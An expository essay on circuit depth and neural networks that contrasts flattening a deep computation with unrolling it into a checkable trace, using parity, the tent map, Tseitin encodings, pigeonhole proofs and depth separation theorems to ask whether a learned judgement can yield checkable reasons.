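# Flattening a deep computation versus listing its steps: what stands in the way of checkable reasons

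## Circuits, depth, and two ways to write out a deep computation

A neural network judges a chess position by taking it in as a list of numbers, passing them through many layers of small arithmetic operations, and producing a number that estimates which side stands better. People who have to rely on such a judgement often also want reasons, set out in steps that somebody can check. People disagree about whether a learned judgement can always be turned into reasons of that kind, partly because "writing out a computation" can mean more than one thing.

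A deep computation can be written out in two ways. Flattening means rewriting it with very few layers, which can make it exponentially larger. Unrolling means keeping its structure and listing every intermediate value it produces for a given input, which gives a record about as long as the computation itself. People who argue that learned judgements resist checking often describe unrolling but use size estimates for flattening. Distinguishing the two requires a little vocabulary from computer science and a couple of examples small enough to count by hand.

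### Circuits, size and depth

A circuit is a fixed network of simple operations, called gates. Each gate takes its inputs from the problem's input or from earlier gates, so there are no loops. In a Boolean circuit the values are bits, 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is, and a NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. An XOR gate ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which measures how many operations must happen one after another even with unlimited parallel computation.

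A neural network that works on inputs of a fixed length is also a circuit, with numbers in place of bits. Its most common gate is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. For a single input, the graph of one unit is a flat line that bends once into a slope. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, define the size of such a network as the number of units in its hidden layers, the layers between input and output. They also prove that ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions. The inputs of such a function can be divided into finitely many regions, called linear regions, each with a single linear formula.

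How fast a size grows with the input length n matters more than the size at any one length. Growth like n^2 or n^3 is polynomial, and growth like 2^n, which doubles with every added bit, is exponential. When n is 20, these three expressions equal 400, 8,000 and 1,048,576. When n is 40, they equal 1,600, 64,000 and about 1.1 trillion. A faster computer or a larger team of checkers can keep up with polynomial growth for a long while, but can hardly keep up with exponential growth at all.

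Flattening a deep circuit means replacing it with a circuit of small fixed depth that gives the same output on every input but keeps none of the intermediate values. Unrolling it means writing down the value of every gate, in order, for one particular input. This record is called the trace.

### The parity of 20 bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. For 20 bits, the obvious circuit is a chain. One XOR gate combines bits 1 and 2, the next combines that result with bit 3, and so on to bit 20. This chain has 19 gates and depth 19. Pairing the bits off as in a knockout tournament also takes 19 gates but has depth 5.

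Unrolling the chain is easy. For the input 1011 0010 1110 0011 0101, the trace is the list of 19 running parities, 1011 1001 0111 1011 001. Its last entry, 1, is the output and means that the input has an odd number of 1s. Anyone can check an entry by looking at the entry before it and one input bit. For example, the seventh entry should be the XOR of the sixth entry (0) and the eighth input bit (0), which is 0, as listed. This is a local check, meaning that it involves one entry of the trace and the few values used to compute it.

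The same function can also be written in a flat form, usually an OR of ANDs. Each AND, called a term, combines literals, which are input bits or their negations. A term outputs 1 when all its literals hold, and the OR outputs 1 when at least one term does. Any function of bits can be written this way by using one term for each input on which the function outputs 1. Half of the 2^20 possible inputs contain an odd number of 1s, so for parity this method gives 2^19 = 524,288 terms of 20 literals each, or more than ten million literals. Reading one term per second without stopping would take about six days.

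The list cannot be made shorter. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (Emdin, Kulikov and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof for the mirror-image form, an AND of ORs, and the same argument works here. If a term left out bit 7, we could take an input that satisfies the term and flip that bit. The term would still hold, so the output would still be 1, but flipping one bit always changes the parity. Every term must therefore include all 20 bits. Each term then accepts exactly one input, so there must be as many terms as there are odd strings.

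The proof relies on parity's high sensitivity, meaning that flipping any bit of any input changes the answer. A function without that property may flatten without growing. The AND of 20 bits, for example, is a single term. Flattening does not always greatly increase size, but it does for some functions that have very small deep circuits. Parity's deep circuit stays small even without XOR gates. With every two-input gate allowed except XOR and its negation, parity needs 3(n − 1) gates, a known figure that Emdin and colleagues cite, which comes to 57 for 20 bits.

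The flat form of parity is also a poor reason for the output. Each term describes one input completely, so the expression is effectively a list of the odd strings, and looking up an input in it gives no hint that counting is involved.

### The tent map, applied 20 times

The same contrast appears in a network of ReLU units working on real numbers. The tent map takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns 2x if x is at most 1/2, and 2(1 − x) if it is more. The graph climbs from 0 to 1 and comes back down. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, where the function goes by the name of mirror map, writes it with three ReLUs:

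max(0, 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2))

The outer ReLU does nothing except clip the negative values that arise outside the interval, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains. For inputs between 0 and 1 the two inner units are enough, and their weighted sum can go straight into the two units of the next layer. Because the output again lies between 0 and 1, one can stack as many copies as one likes. Twenty applications take 20 layers of two units, 40 units in all. (The online chapter *Depth Efficiency and Separation Theorems* spends three units per layer and arrives at 60.)

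Each application folds the graph at half its height and stretches it back to full height, which doubles the number of straight pieces. One application gives 2 pieces, two give 4, and twenty give 2^20 = 1,048,576, which form 524,288 teeth.

A network with a single hidden layer cannot fold. Each unit contributes one bend at one fixed place, and the output is a weighted sum of the units, so m units produce at most m bends and m + 1 pieces. Arora and colleagues show that a function of one variable with p pieces needs at least p − 1 units in one hidden layer, and that p units always suffice. An exact flat copy of the 40-unit network therefore needs either 1,048,575 or 1,048,576 units. Depth separation theorems show that even an approximate flat copy needs a very large number of units. Telgarsky (2016) proved one of these theorems for a wide range of gates in *benefits of depth in neural networks*.

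The trace, meanwhile, is 20 numbers (or 40, if one prefers to record both units of every layer). For the input 0.137 it runs as follows:

0.274, 0.548, 0.904, 0.192, 0.384, 0.768, 0.464, 0.928, 0.144, 0.288, 0.576, 0.848, 0.304, 0.608, 0.784, 0.432, 0.864, 0.272, 0.544, 0.912

Each entry in the trace is the tent map applied to the previous entry, which is easy to check with a calculator. At every step the current value lies in the left or right half of the interval, and the sequence of 20 lefts and rights identifies exactly one of the 2^20 (about a million) pieces. The flattened network has to cover every possible sequence, while the trace follows only the one this input takes.

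Counting "20 numbers" understates the length of the trace, because each number needs enough digits. Every fold doubles the distance between nearby values. Changing the input from 0.137 to 0.1370001 moves the output from 0.912 to 0.983. Rounding an input to three decimal places introduces an error of up to 0.0005, which eleven folds can enlarge to the width of the whole interval. Rounding to eight places leaves an error of about 0.005 after 20 folds. As a rule of thumb, each number needs one binary digit per fold, plus the number of digits that should be correct at the end. The whole trace then takes a few hundred bits. For k folds it takes roughly k^2 bits, so its length still grows only polynomially.

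The checks must also be exact, or nearly so. If a checker accepts every entry that is right to within 0.0005, this trace offers no protection, because an error of less than four millionths in the first entry can produce any desired final value even if every later step is correct. Parity avoids this problem because a bit is either right or wrong.

This steepness also makes the tent map a somewhat extreme example of the power of depth. After 20 folds, its slopes are plus or minus 2^20, or about a million. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a network's size by a norm, roughly the magnitude of its weights, instead of by its number of units, and on that measure depth loses its advantage for the sawtooth. If the tent is scaled down to half its height or less, composing it with itself only rescales the existing tooth and adds no new ones. The theorems about unit counts above still hold,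 but they apply to one measure of size and to a function whose very steep slopes a network would have to learn.

### Naming a value and using it again

A counting argument in Telgarsky partly explains why the deep version stays so small. Widening a layer is like adding functions together, and the sum of two piecewise linear functions with k and l pieces has at most k + l pieces. Stacking layers is like feeding one function into the other, which can produce k times l pieces. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) likewise attributes the exponential complexity of deep piecewise linear networks to the reuse and composition of features from one layer to the next.

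Writing the computation as one long formula, with no names for intermediate results, shows how much reuse saves. In the two-unit formula for the tent map, 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2), the letter x occurs twice. Substituting the formula for x in both places gives four occurrences, and after 20 folds there are 1,048,576. The circuit computes the output of each fold once and sends it along two wires, but the formula needs a separate copy for every use, and each copy contains copies of everything before it.

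Computer scientists describe this as the difference between a graph and a tree. In a graph, several gates may use the same earlier gate, whereas in a tree each gate feeds exactly one other, so turning a graph into a tree duplicates whatever the gates shared. The same duplication occurs in the parity chain if XOR is written in simpler gates, as (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b), where a and b each occur twice. Written out in full, the chain has 1,572,862 literals, but rearranging it into the tournament version first reduces this to 448. So, at least for some functions, expanding a circuit into a tree increases its size much less than flattening it does. The 448-literal formula is still some ten levels deep, and getting down to two levels takes half a million terms whichever version one starts from.

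The logician Grigori Tseitin found a way around the copying in the 1960s, and his method, the Tseitin transformation, is still the standard way to hand a circuit to a program that solves logical puzzles. It gives the output of every gate a variable of its own. For each gate it then adds a few short clauses (a clause is an OR of literals) that all hold exactly when the new variable has the right value. For an XOR gate with inputs a and b and output y there are four:

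- a OR b OR NOT y
- a OR NOT b OR y
- NOT a OR b OR y
- NOT a OR NOT b OR NOT y

The two inputs and the output of an XOR gate can take eight combinations of values. Four of these are wrong, and each gate needs four clauses to rule them out, one per combination. The parity chain has 19 gates, so the transformation yields 76 clauses. One more clause, containing only the last variable, requires the output to be 1, which brings the total to 77 clauses of at most three literals each.

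One need not name every intermediate value to get most of the benefit. Emdin and colleagues describe a construction that cuts the input into blocks and names only the running parity at the end of each block but the last. For 20 bits it works out like this, with the full Tseitin transformation in the last row:

| Named intermediate parities | Clauses | Variables in the longest clause |
|---|---|---|
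| 0 | 524,288 | 20 |
| 1 | 2,048 | 11 |
| 3 | 192 | 7 |
| 9 | 72 | 4 |
| 19 | 77 | 3 |

Naming just one value, the parity of the first ten bits, removes more than 99 per cent of the clauses. Emdin and colleagues also prove that with s named values, the number of clauses must grow roughly like 2^(n/(s + 1)), which is still exponential in n if s is fixed. However many values are named, at least 3n − 9 clauses are needed, which is 51 for 20 bits.

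### The pigeonhole principle, with and without new names

Mathematical proofs show the same effect, and the gap between proofs with names and proofs without them is one of the classic results of the field. The example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. To prove this in a logical proof system, one writes down the opposite claim and derives a contradiction. For 21 pigeons and 20 holes, the claim uses 420 variables, one for each statement "pigeon i sits in hole j". Twenty-one clauses require each pigeon to sit in some hole, and 4,200 more require that no two pigeons share one.

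Resolution is a proof system with one rule, which derives "A or B" from the clauses "A or x" and "B or not x". A refutation applies this rule repeatedly until it reaches the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. Haken (1985) proved in *The intractability of resolution* that no polynomial bounds the length of resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle. Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Lecture 20*, state the theorem in a form where the length grows exponentially in n.

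Nordström and de Rezende present a later proof by Pavel Pudlák that recasts the problem as a game between a defendant and a prosecutor. The defendant claims that the pigeons fit. The prosecutor asks about one pigeon and one hole at a time and remembers only the answers in his notes, some of which he may throw away. He follows an instruction book with a page for every set of notes that can come up. A short resolution refutation would give a book with few pages. But a defendant who secretly puts a random quarter of the pigeons into random holes, and answers "no" about the others for as long as possible, can avoid being caught in a contradiction until the prosecutor has detailed notes on n/4 pigeons at the same time. There are so many ways for that to happen that the book needs exponentially many pages.

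Extended resolution, which also goes back to Tseitin, differs from resolution only in that a proof may introduce a new variable as shorthand for a formula. Hirsch (2026), in *Cutting Planes and other proof systems*, calls this a very natural trick in an ordinary mathematical proof and applies it to the pigeons. Suppose n pigeons sit in n − 1 holes, no two in the same hole. The proof removes the last pigeon and closes the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the hole the removed pigeon left. A new variable for "pigeon i now sits in hole j" is shorthand for "pigeon i sat in hole j before, or the last pigeon sat in hole j and pigeon i sat in the last hole". From the old clauses one can derive the same clauses for the new variables, with one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole. The argument repeats until two pigeons remain for one hole, which is a contradiction. For 21 pigeons,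 this takes 2,660 new variables in total.

Stephen Cook built proofs of this kind by hand in 1976. *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (Grosof, Zhang and Heule, 2022) reports that their length grows like n^4 and reduces this to n^3 in the proof format that modern solvers use. Plain resolution allows a proof to use a derived line more than once, but it has no way to name a compound fact and then reason about the name. Every line has to be an OR of the original statements about pigeons and holes, and facts such as "this is where the pigeon ends up after the reshuffle" have no short expression in that form.

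### With the trace supplied, the check is shallow

An AND of ORs for the parity of 20 bits provably needs 524,288 clauses, but the Tseitin transformation produces an AND of ORs with 77. These counts seem to contradict each other, since both formulas are circuits of depth two.

The two expressions have different inputs. The 524,288-clause expression takes 20 bits and computes their parity. The 77-clause expression takes 39 bits, consisting of the 20 input bits and the 19 entries of the trace, and checks whether the trace is correct and ends in 1. Whoever produced the trace has already done the deep computation. In the terminology of *The CNF Encoding Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux, 2026), the short formula is an encoding of parity, meaning that an input has parity 1 if and only if some setting of the extra variables satisfies all the clauses. The extra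 variables hold a witness, which is information that makes a claim easy for a checker to verify.

Checking a supplied trace is a shallow task, a conjunction of local checks of constant size. The depth of the original computation remains in producing the trace, which still has to proceed step by step. The checks can happen in any order or all at once. Seventy-seven people could take one clause each, and nobody would have to look at more than three bits. Combining their verdicts takes an AND with 77 inputs, which would be seven levels of two-input gates, and the number of levels grows only with the logarithm of the number of checks. A false trace fails at least one check, because for a given input only the true setting of the 19 values satisfies all the gate clauses.

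Removing the witness brings back the exponential size. To eliminate the extra variables, one has to write out a copy of the clauses for every possible setting of them and join the copies with an OR. Emdin and colleagues show that s extra variables lead to 2^s copies, which for 19 running parities is again 524,288.

The same approach works for computations in general, and it is the idea behind the Cook–Levin theorem, one of the founding results of complexity theory. Suppose we write down the full state of a computing machine at every moment of its run, one row per moment. Each entry depends on only a few neighbouring entries in the row before, so the statement "this table is a valid run" can be written as many small checks joined by AND. Krapivin and colleagues trace how the resulting formula became smaller. The original theorem turns a computation of n steps into a formula of polynomial size,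 and later versions need only about n clauses, up to logarithmic factors. For circuits, Tseitin showed that n gates can be translated into a number of clauses proportional to n, which is as good as one could hope for.

A short trace is short only relative to the computation. For most functions of n bits, even the smallest circuit is exponentially large, so no short trace exists. This gives little reason to blame size for the trouble with neural networks, since any network that somebody has run is a circuit small enough to run. A witness also need not be a trace. Krapivin and colleagues prove that every function of n bits has an encoding whose number of clauses is proportional to the square root of 2^n, while the Tseitin transformation of the best circuit gives a bound of about 2^n/n. Checking a guessed witness against the clauses can sometimes take far less work than checking a record of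 how a machine reached the answer.

A large network performs an enormous number of operations on a single input, and a trace of the computation has an entry for each one. The trace is too long for a person to read, but a computer can read it, and some protocols let a checker check the trace without reading all of it.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Suppose the tenth gate in the parity chain is mistakenly an OR gate instead of an XOR gate. The two gates differ only when both their inputs are 1, which happens here for a quarter of all inputs to the circuit, and on that quarter the circuit gives the wrong parity. Unrolling the circuit on one of those inputs still produces a trace that passes every local check against the circuit as built, because each entry follows from the entries that feed it by the gate that is actually there.

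This trace establishes the execution claim that this network produced this output on this input. It is as good as proof of that claim. It would expose a party that ran a different network, altered an intermediate value or made up the result.

The claim that the output is true is a separate one, a correctness claim for one input. For parity, anyone can easily check it by counting the 1s in the string, without using the trace. For the chess network, the trace can prove that the arithmetic gives +0.8 for White. But whether White really stands better depends on what the players can do from that position, and the trace contains information about that only insofar as someone can read its entries as facts about chess.

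A correctness claim can also cover a whole class of inputs, for example that the circuit gives the right parity for every 20-bit string. One trace covers only one of the 1,048,576 strings. If the claim is false, it has a short refutation, consisting of a single string on which the circuit goes wrong, its trace, and a count of its 1s. A true claim has no witness that simple, because it means that no such string exists. Hirsch describes the same asymmetry for formulas. A satisfying assignment is enough to show that a formula is satisfiable. Whether some proof system has a polynomial-length proof of unsatisfiability for every unsatisfiable formula is an open problem, equivalent to whether the complexity classes NP and co-NP are equal.

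Some claims about all inputs can still be proved very briefly, including the claim that the parity chain is correct. The first gate computes the parity of the first two bits. If a later gate receives the parity of the bits so far, XORing it with the next bit gives the parity with that bit included. This two-line proof holds for chains of any length and replaces a million traces. But it depends on knowing that each intermediate value represents the parity of the bits so far, and nobody can read what the values represent off the 19 bits of a single trace.

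## The view that size is the obstacle: shallow equivalents can be exponentially large

People who ask for the reasons behind a judgement usually expect something flat, with conditions that refer directly to the thing being judged, such as a chess position. The rule "if White is a rook up and Black has no attack, White is winning" joins a few such conditions with an AND. A list of cases joins several rules like this with an OR. A decision tree, a flowchart of questions with an answer at each end point, or leaf, amounts to a list of cases because each path to a leaf is an AND of the replies along it. If a deep computation has no flat equivalent of manageable size, nobody can write out its reasons in this form, however clear each condition may be.

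Several theorems support this view by showing that such computations exist. (Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who study debates between AI systems, have a related worry about human arguments that grow exponentially long.)

### Parity at every fixed depth

An OR of ANDs for the parity of 20 bits needs 524,288 terms, but a circuit with one more layer can compute it with 97 gates. This circuit splits the bits into five blocks of four. The total is odd for 16 of the 32 combinations of block parities. For each of the 16, one AND over a set of ORs checks whether the blocks have those parities, and a final OR joins the 16 results. Because the ANDs can share their ORs, the circuit uses only 80 ORs, 16 ANDs and the final OR.

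That does not last as the input grows. For 1,000 bits the same recipe takes about 32 billion gates, while the chain of XOR gates takes 999. Håstad's *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits* proved in the 1980s that no other recipe does much better. A depth-k parity circuit built from AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs per gate, needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/(k − 1))) gates, where c is a positive constant that depends on k. The exponent falls from roughly n at depth 2 to roughly the square root of n at depth 3 and the cube root at depth 4. To keep the size polynomial, the depth has to grow with n, essentially as log n / log log n.

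The proof removes one layer at a time. It sets most of the input bits to random values and leaves the rest free. The remaining circuit still computes the parity of the free bits, or its opposite, but its lowest layers become much simpler, since a single 1 makes an OR true and a single 0 makes an AND false. Håstad's main lemma, now known as the switching lemma, applies to an AND of ORs with at most t inputs each. If each bit is left free with a small probability p, the chance that the result cannot be rewritten as an OR of ANDs with fewer than s inputs each is below (5pt)^s. After the rewriting, two neighbouring layers consist of ORs and merge into one, so the circuit loses a layer without growing much. Repeating this reduces the circuit to depth 2, where parity is known to require an exponentially large circuit.

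Håstad shows that for every k, some functions have circuits of linear size at depth k but need exponential size at depth k − 1. *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (2015) gives the lower bound as exp(n^Ω(1/k)), where Ω means "at least a constant times". Michael Sipser introduced these functions, which alternate layers of ANDs and ORs. The same alternation appears in chess when White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has a move, and so on. The theorem does not apply directly to chess, because the outcomes at the ends of the lines are not independent inputs, but it shows that "there is a move such that for every reply" has no short flat form in general.

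The size of a shallow circuit for parity depends on the choice of gates. Let s be the number of 1s among 20 bits. A zigzag function that equals 0 at every even s and 1 at every odd s has 20 straight pieces, so one hidden layer of 20 ReLU units computes parity exactly. Parity is also no obstacle for anyone who accepts "count the 1s and see whether the number is odd" as a reason. Showing that flattening can make a neural network much larger therefore requires functions other than parity.

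### Counting the pieces

The tent map from the previous section is such a function. The full proof that it is hard to flatten is short and has two parts.

The first part bounds the number of straight pieces in the output of a ReLU network with one input and L hidden layers of at most m units each. Suppose each unit in one layer outputs a function with at most p pieces. A unit in the next layer first forms a weighted sum of up to m of these functions. The sum can bend only where one of them bends, so it has at most mp pieces. The unit then replaces negative values with zero. Each straight piece crosses zero at most once, so this step at most doubles the count, to 2mp. Units in the first layer start from a straight line and produce at most 2 pieces each. Each later hidden layer multiplies this bound by 2m, and the final sum multiplies it by m, so the output has at most (2m)^L pieces.

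The tent map applied k times has 2^k pieces, so an exact copy with L hidden layers of m units each needs (2m)^L ≥ 2^k. For k = 20, each layer needs at least 2 units if there are ten hidden layers, 16 if there are four, and 512 if there are two. With one hidden layer, the bound is 524,288 units, and the number actually needed is about twice that. Most of the increase in width comes from removing the last few layers.

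The second part deals with approximate copies. The sawtooth crosses the horizontal line at height 1/2 a total of 2^k times. Between neighbouring crossings, it forms 2^k − 1 complete triangles with the line, alternately above and below it, each of area 1/2^(k + 2). An approximation with q pieces changes sides at most q times, so over long stretches it stays on one side of the line and misses every triangle on the other. It misses at least 2^(k − 1) − q − 1 triangles in total, and each miss adds at least the triangle's area to the error. If q is smaller than 2^k/4, the average error is at least 1/16. For comparison, a network that outputs 1/2 for every input has an average error of 1/4. For 20 applications, a network with one hidden layer needs at least 262,143 units to get below 1/16.

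Telgarsky proved the general version in 2016. For every k, there is a network with on the order of k^3 layers and a constant number of units per layer that a network with on the order of k layers can approximate only if it has at least on the order of 2^k units. The theorem covers maximum gates, thresholds and piecewise polynomials as well as ReLUs.

The same paper has a stronger bound for boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many trees. This is the result closest to explicit reasons. With one input, a tree is a step function with at most as many steps as leaves. When trees are added, their step counts add rather than multiply, because no tree takes another's output as its input. Telgarsky shows that such a sum needs on the order of 2^(k^3) nodes, while the neural network needs on the order of k^3 units.

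### One layer more or less

Neural network researchers usually count the output as a layer, so a depth-2 network has one hidden layer and a depth-3 network has two. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir showed in 2016 that depth-3 networks of polynomial width can express some functions of n real inputs that depth-2 networks need exponential width to approximate (summarised in Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026, *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*).

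The proof uses Fourier analysis, which splits a function into waves of different frequencies and directions. A unit in a single hidden layer responds to the input along one direction only, so all its waves run in that direction. Eldan and Shamir's target depends roughly on the distance from the origin and oscillates as the distance grows, so its waves run in every direction. In many dimensions, waves from a small set of directions capture almost none of the target. A network with two hidden layers avoids this problem, because the first layer can approximate the sum of the squared coordinates and the second can apply the oscillation to that sum.

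Later results hold under milder conditions. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2025), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, start from the problem of deciding whether two bit strings both have a 1 at an odd number of positions. Flat circuits with weights of moderate size are known to need exponentially many gates for this. The proof randomly scrambles each input without changing the answer, which turns a network that is right on most inputs into one that is right on all of them. Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure*, use normally distributed inputs and check their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

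| Depth 3 against depth 2 | Inputs | Slope of the target | Error the flat network cannot beat | Weights of the flat network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir | Heavy-tailed distribution made for the proof | Constant, after rescaling | About 1/n^5 | Any |
| Safran and colleagues | Unit ball, clustered near exponentially many points | Constant | 0.05 | At most exponential |
| Bortolotto and colleagues | Standard Gaussian | Grows with n | A small constant | Less than exponential |

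For ten years nobody could prove an exponential gap in width between two fixed depths when the shallower one was 3 or more. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) proved one in August 2026 for every pair of neighbouring depths k and k + 1, with k at least 2. For each k, there is a function of n inputs, with values between 0 and 1 and slope at most 1, that a network of depth k + 1 computes with width at most a constant times n^4. A network of depth k has a mean squared error of at least 1/24 on this function unless its width exceeds 2^n/(2n(k − 1)), which is about 3 × 10^27 for 100 inputs and k = 3.

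Safran builds the function from a tent in one coordinate, which no linear function can match with a squared error below 1/12 (the constant 1/2 achieves exactly that). Adding a layer produces 2^n shrunken copies of the function, placed so that no hyperplane cuts more than n of them. Each unit in the first layer bends only along one hyperplane, so w units can bend within at most wn copies. On every other copy, the first layer is linear and merges with the second, so a network with one layer fewer has to match the previous function. Repeating this argument down to the tent lowers the 1/12 bound by at most half, so a narrow network's squared error is at least 1/24.

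In *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, Krishnan and Mossel (2026) study a function of n bits that assigns a different prime to each bit, multiplies the primes whose bits are 1, and takes the square root. A ReLU network of constant width and depth n + 1 computes this exactly, one factor per layer. Any network of width w and depth r that does so must satisfy w^r = Ω(2^n), so a network of polynomial width needs depth of at least about n/log n. This bound holds because, for a given input, the output is a sum of fixed numbers, one for each path through the network along which every unit is active. There are at most on the order of w^r paths. None of the 2^n square roots is a sum of rational multiples of the others, so producing them all takes at least 2^n fixed numbers.

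### How far the theorems reach

Krishnan and Mossel's bound holds only for exact computation with unlimited precision. If the first N binary digits are enough, a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the result by adding logarithms instead of multiplying. In a threshold circuit, every gate adds up weighted bits and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set value. A chess evaluation doesn't need unlimited precision, so the theorem is weak support for the view that size is the obstacle to checkable reasons.

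The tent map is not a much better example once its input is written in digits. Applying it 20 times to a binary number means deleting the first 20 digits after the point and, if the 20th was a 1, flipping all the others. For example, 0.137 times 2^20 is 143,654.912. The whole part is even, so the answer is 0.912 (if it were odd, the answer would be 1 − 0.912). This recipe is flat, short and easy to follow. Telgarsky's theorem is still true, but it applies to networks that receive x as a single real number and must produce a line with a million bends.

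Most of the other separations also depend on something exponential. In Safran's hierarchy, all the inputs lie at a distance from the origin that grows like 2 to the power n^3, and rescaling them to an ordinary range makes the slope exponential. Safran has one result that avoids both problems, using a function with slope at most 2√n on an ordinary cube. To copy this function exactly, a depth-3 network needs at least 2^(n − 1)/n units in its first layer, while a depth-4 network needs only polynomial width.

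Daniel Hsu and colleagues proved a theorem in the other direction for smooth functions and evenly spread inputs. If the inputs are uniform on a cube and the function's slope stays below a constant, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate the function to any fixed accuracy. Safran and colleagues conclude from this that results like their own need distributions far from uniform. Chess positions are far from uniform, and shifting one pawn can turn a win into a loss, so the theorem is of little help for chess. It does rule out any general claim that removing depth requires a much larger network. Some natural functions can also be flattened without much width. *The Median is Easier than it Looks* (2026) gives an approximation of the median with constant depth and linear width, and *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) finds that for the maximum of n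 numbers the width has to grow only somewhat faster than n.

Another doubt is whether deep networks can learn these functions. Safran and colleagues point to work showing that the property that makes some functions hard for shallow networks can also keep deep networks from learning them. If that held in general, the theorems would concern functions that never turn up in a trained network. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) gives a counterexample. Its function takes inputs of +1 and −1 and adds up products of pairs, products of fours, products of eights and so on, up to the product of all n inputs. A network with about log n layers learns it efficiently, one layer at a time. Networks of constant depth and polynomial width have an error of at least 1/4 on this function, whose typical size is 1, even when the inputs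 are uniformly random.

This answers the doubt about learning, but Ren and colleagues require smooth units and strictly limit the size of the weights. A product of +1s and −1s depends only on how many −1s it contains, so one hidden layer of ReLU units can compute each product by counting, as it does for parity. About n·log₂ n units are enough for the whole function, but this flat network has much larger weights than the theorem allows. The result therefore shows that flat networks with small weights fail, which may well matter for training, but not that a flat equivalent has to be large.

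With only AND, OR and NOT gates, some deep circuits of polynomial size, such as those computing parity, cannot be flattened to constant depth without growing beyond polynomial size. Nobody knows whether this is also true with threshold gates. In August 2026, Safran still described the separation of constant depth from polynomial depth as unknown, despite making progress on ReLU networks in the same paper. Few complexity theorists expect that threshold gates would let every such circuit be flattened at polynomial size, but they have no proof that this is impossible.

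*Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) explains why progress on neural networks had stalled at the same place. It assumes that nearly all inputs lie within a polynomial range, that they do not crowd into tiny regions, and that the function's values are not too large. Then a separation between networks of depth k (4 or more) and some larger constant depth would also separate threshold circuits of depth k − 2 from deeper ones. The proof rebuilds any constant-depth network as one with small weights in which most layers form a threshold circuit, so a shallower threshold circuit would give a shallower network. For k = 4 or 5, proving such a separation would settle old open problems. For k = 6 or more, it would also face the "natural proofs" barrier of Razborov and Rudich, who showed that most known proof methods cannot succeed there if good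 pseudorandom functions exist. Safran's hierarchy avoids these barriers only because its inputs lie exponentially far from the origin.

Krishnan and Mossel find the same barrier for networks with yes-or-no outputs. When z is a whole number, ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 if z is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, so two ReLU units can act as a threshold gate. If shallow ReLU networks with reasonably sized weights cannot compute a function, then shallow threshold circuits could not compute it either. A chess network on a real computer receives digital inputs and works with finite precision, so this open problem applies to it more closely than the theorems about real numbers do.

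### A network rewritten as a decision tree

Flattening has also been tried in practice. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to turn any network with piecewise linear units into a tree with identical outputs, and concludes that neural networks are "interpretable by design".

The construction takes the hidden units one at a time. The first question in the tree is whether the first hidden unit is active, which depends on whether a weighted sum of the inputs is positive. The questions for the rest of the first layer have the same form. Once a path has fixed which first-layer units are active, that layer is linear along the path, so the question for each second-layer unit also depends on a weighted sum of the original inputs. After the last hidden unit, the path ends in a leaf with a linear formula for the output.

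A decision tree equivalent to a network with H hidden units can have 2^H leaves. In Aytekin's small example, removing impossible branches reduces 16 leaves to 5, but a first layer with 64 filters gives at least 2^64 branches, about 18 billion billion, which Aytekin calls intractable. Trees that leave out impossible branches are much smaller than the worst case, but they still grow quickly. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) converts networks with 8 and 4 hidden units into trees of 39 to 398 nodes, and a network with 64 and 32 into a tree of 7,638,684 nodes.

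Monke and colleagues also doubt that the trees explain anything by themselves. Unlike the questions in a tree a person would draw up, each question involves many inputs at once, and they warn that the result may be too complex to understand. They use the tree as an intermediate step to compute how much each input contributed to the output. They also repair gaps in the earlier derivations, such as missing bias terms. Jaakkola and Lee's *Locally Constant Networks* approaches the equivalence from the opposite side and shows that M neurons can represent a tree of this kind with 2^M leaves, because the branches share parameters, which they no longer do once the tree is written out.

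Still, a person who wants to know about one decision needs only one path through the tree. For the network with 96 hidden units, that path has at most 96 questions. The tree has millions of nodes because it covers every path an input could take. Each question corresponds to one hidden unit, so the path is close to a trace, except that it expresses everything in terms of the original inputs and drops the intermediate values.

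### What follows for reasons

A depth separation theorem shows that a small deep network computes a function and that every shallow network computing it is large. The small network has few values to record, which limits the length of the trace, so none of these theorems is evidence that a trace must be long. Krishnan and Mossel's square root needs one running product per input bit, and each product can stay a whole number until the end. Safran's function with 100 inputs and k = 3 has a trace of several hundred million values, up to a constant factor, each with very many digits. No person could read that trace, but it is far smaller than the shallow network, which has 10^27 units.

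The size argument holds against anyone who insists that reasons go from the input to the verdict in one or two steps, with nothing in between. Few human experts explain themselves that way. A chess commentator refers to a weak square or a lasting initiative, each of which is shorthand for an earlier judgement, and a mathematician proves a lemma once and then cites it. Both would have to write far more if they could refer only to the positions of the pieces or the axioms.

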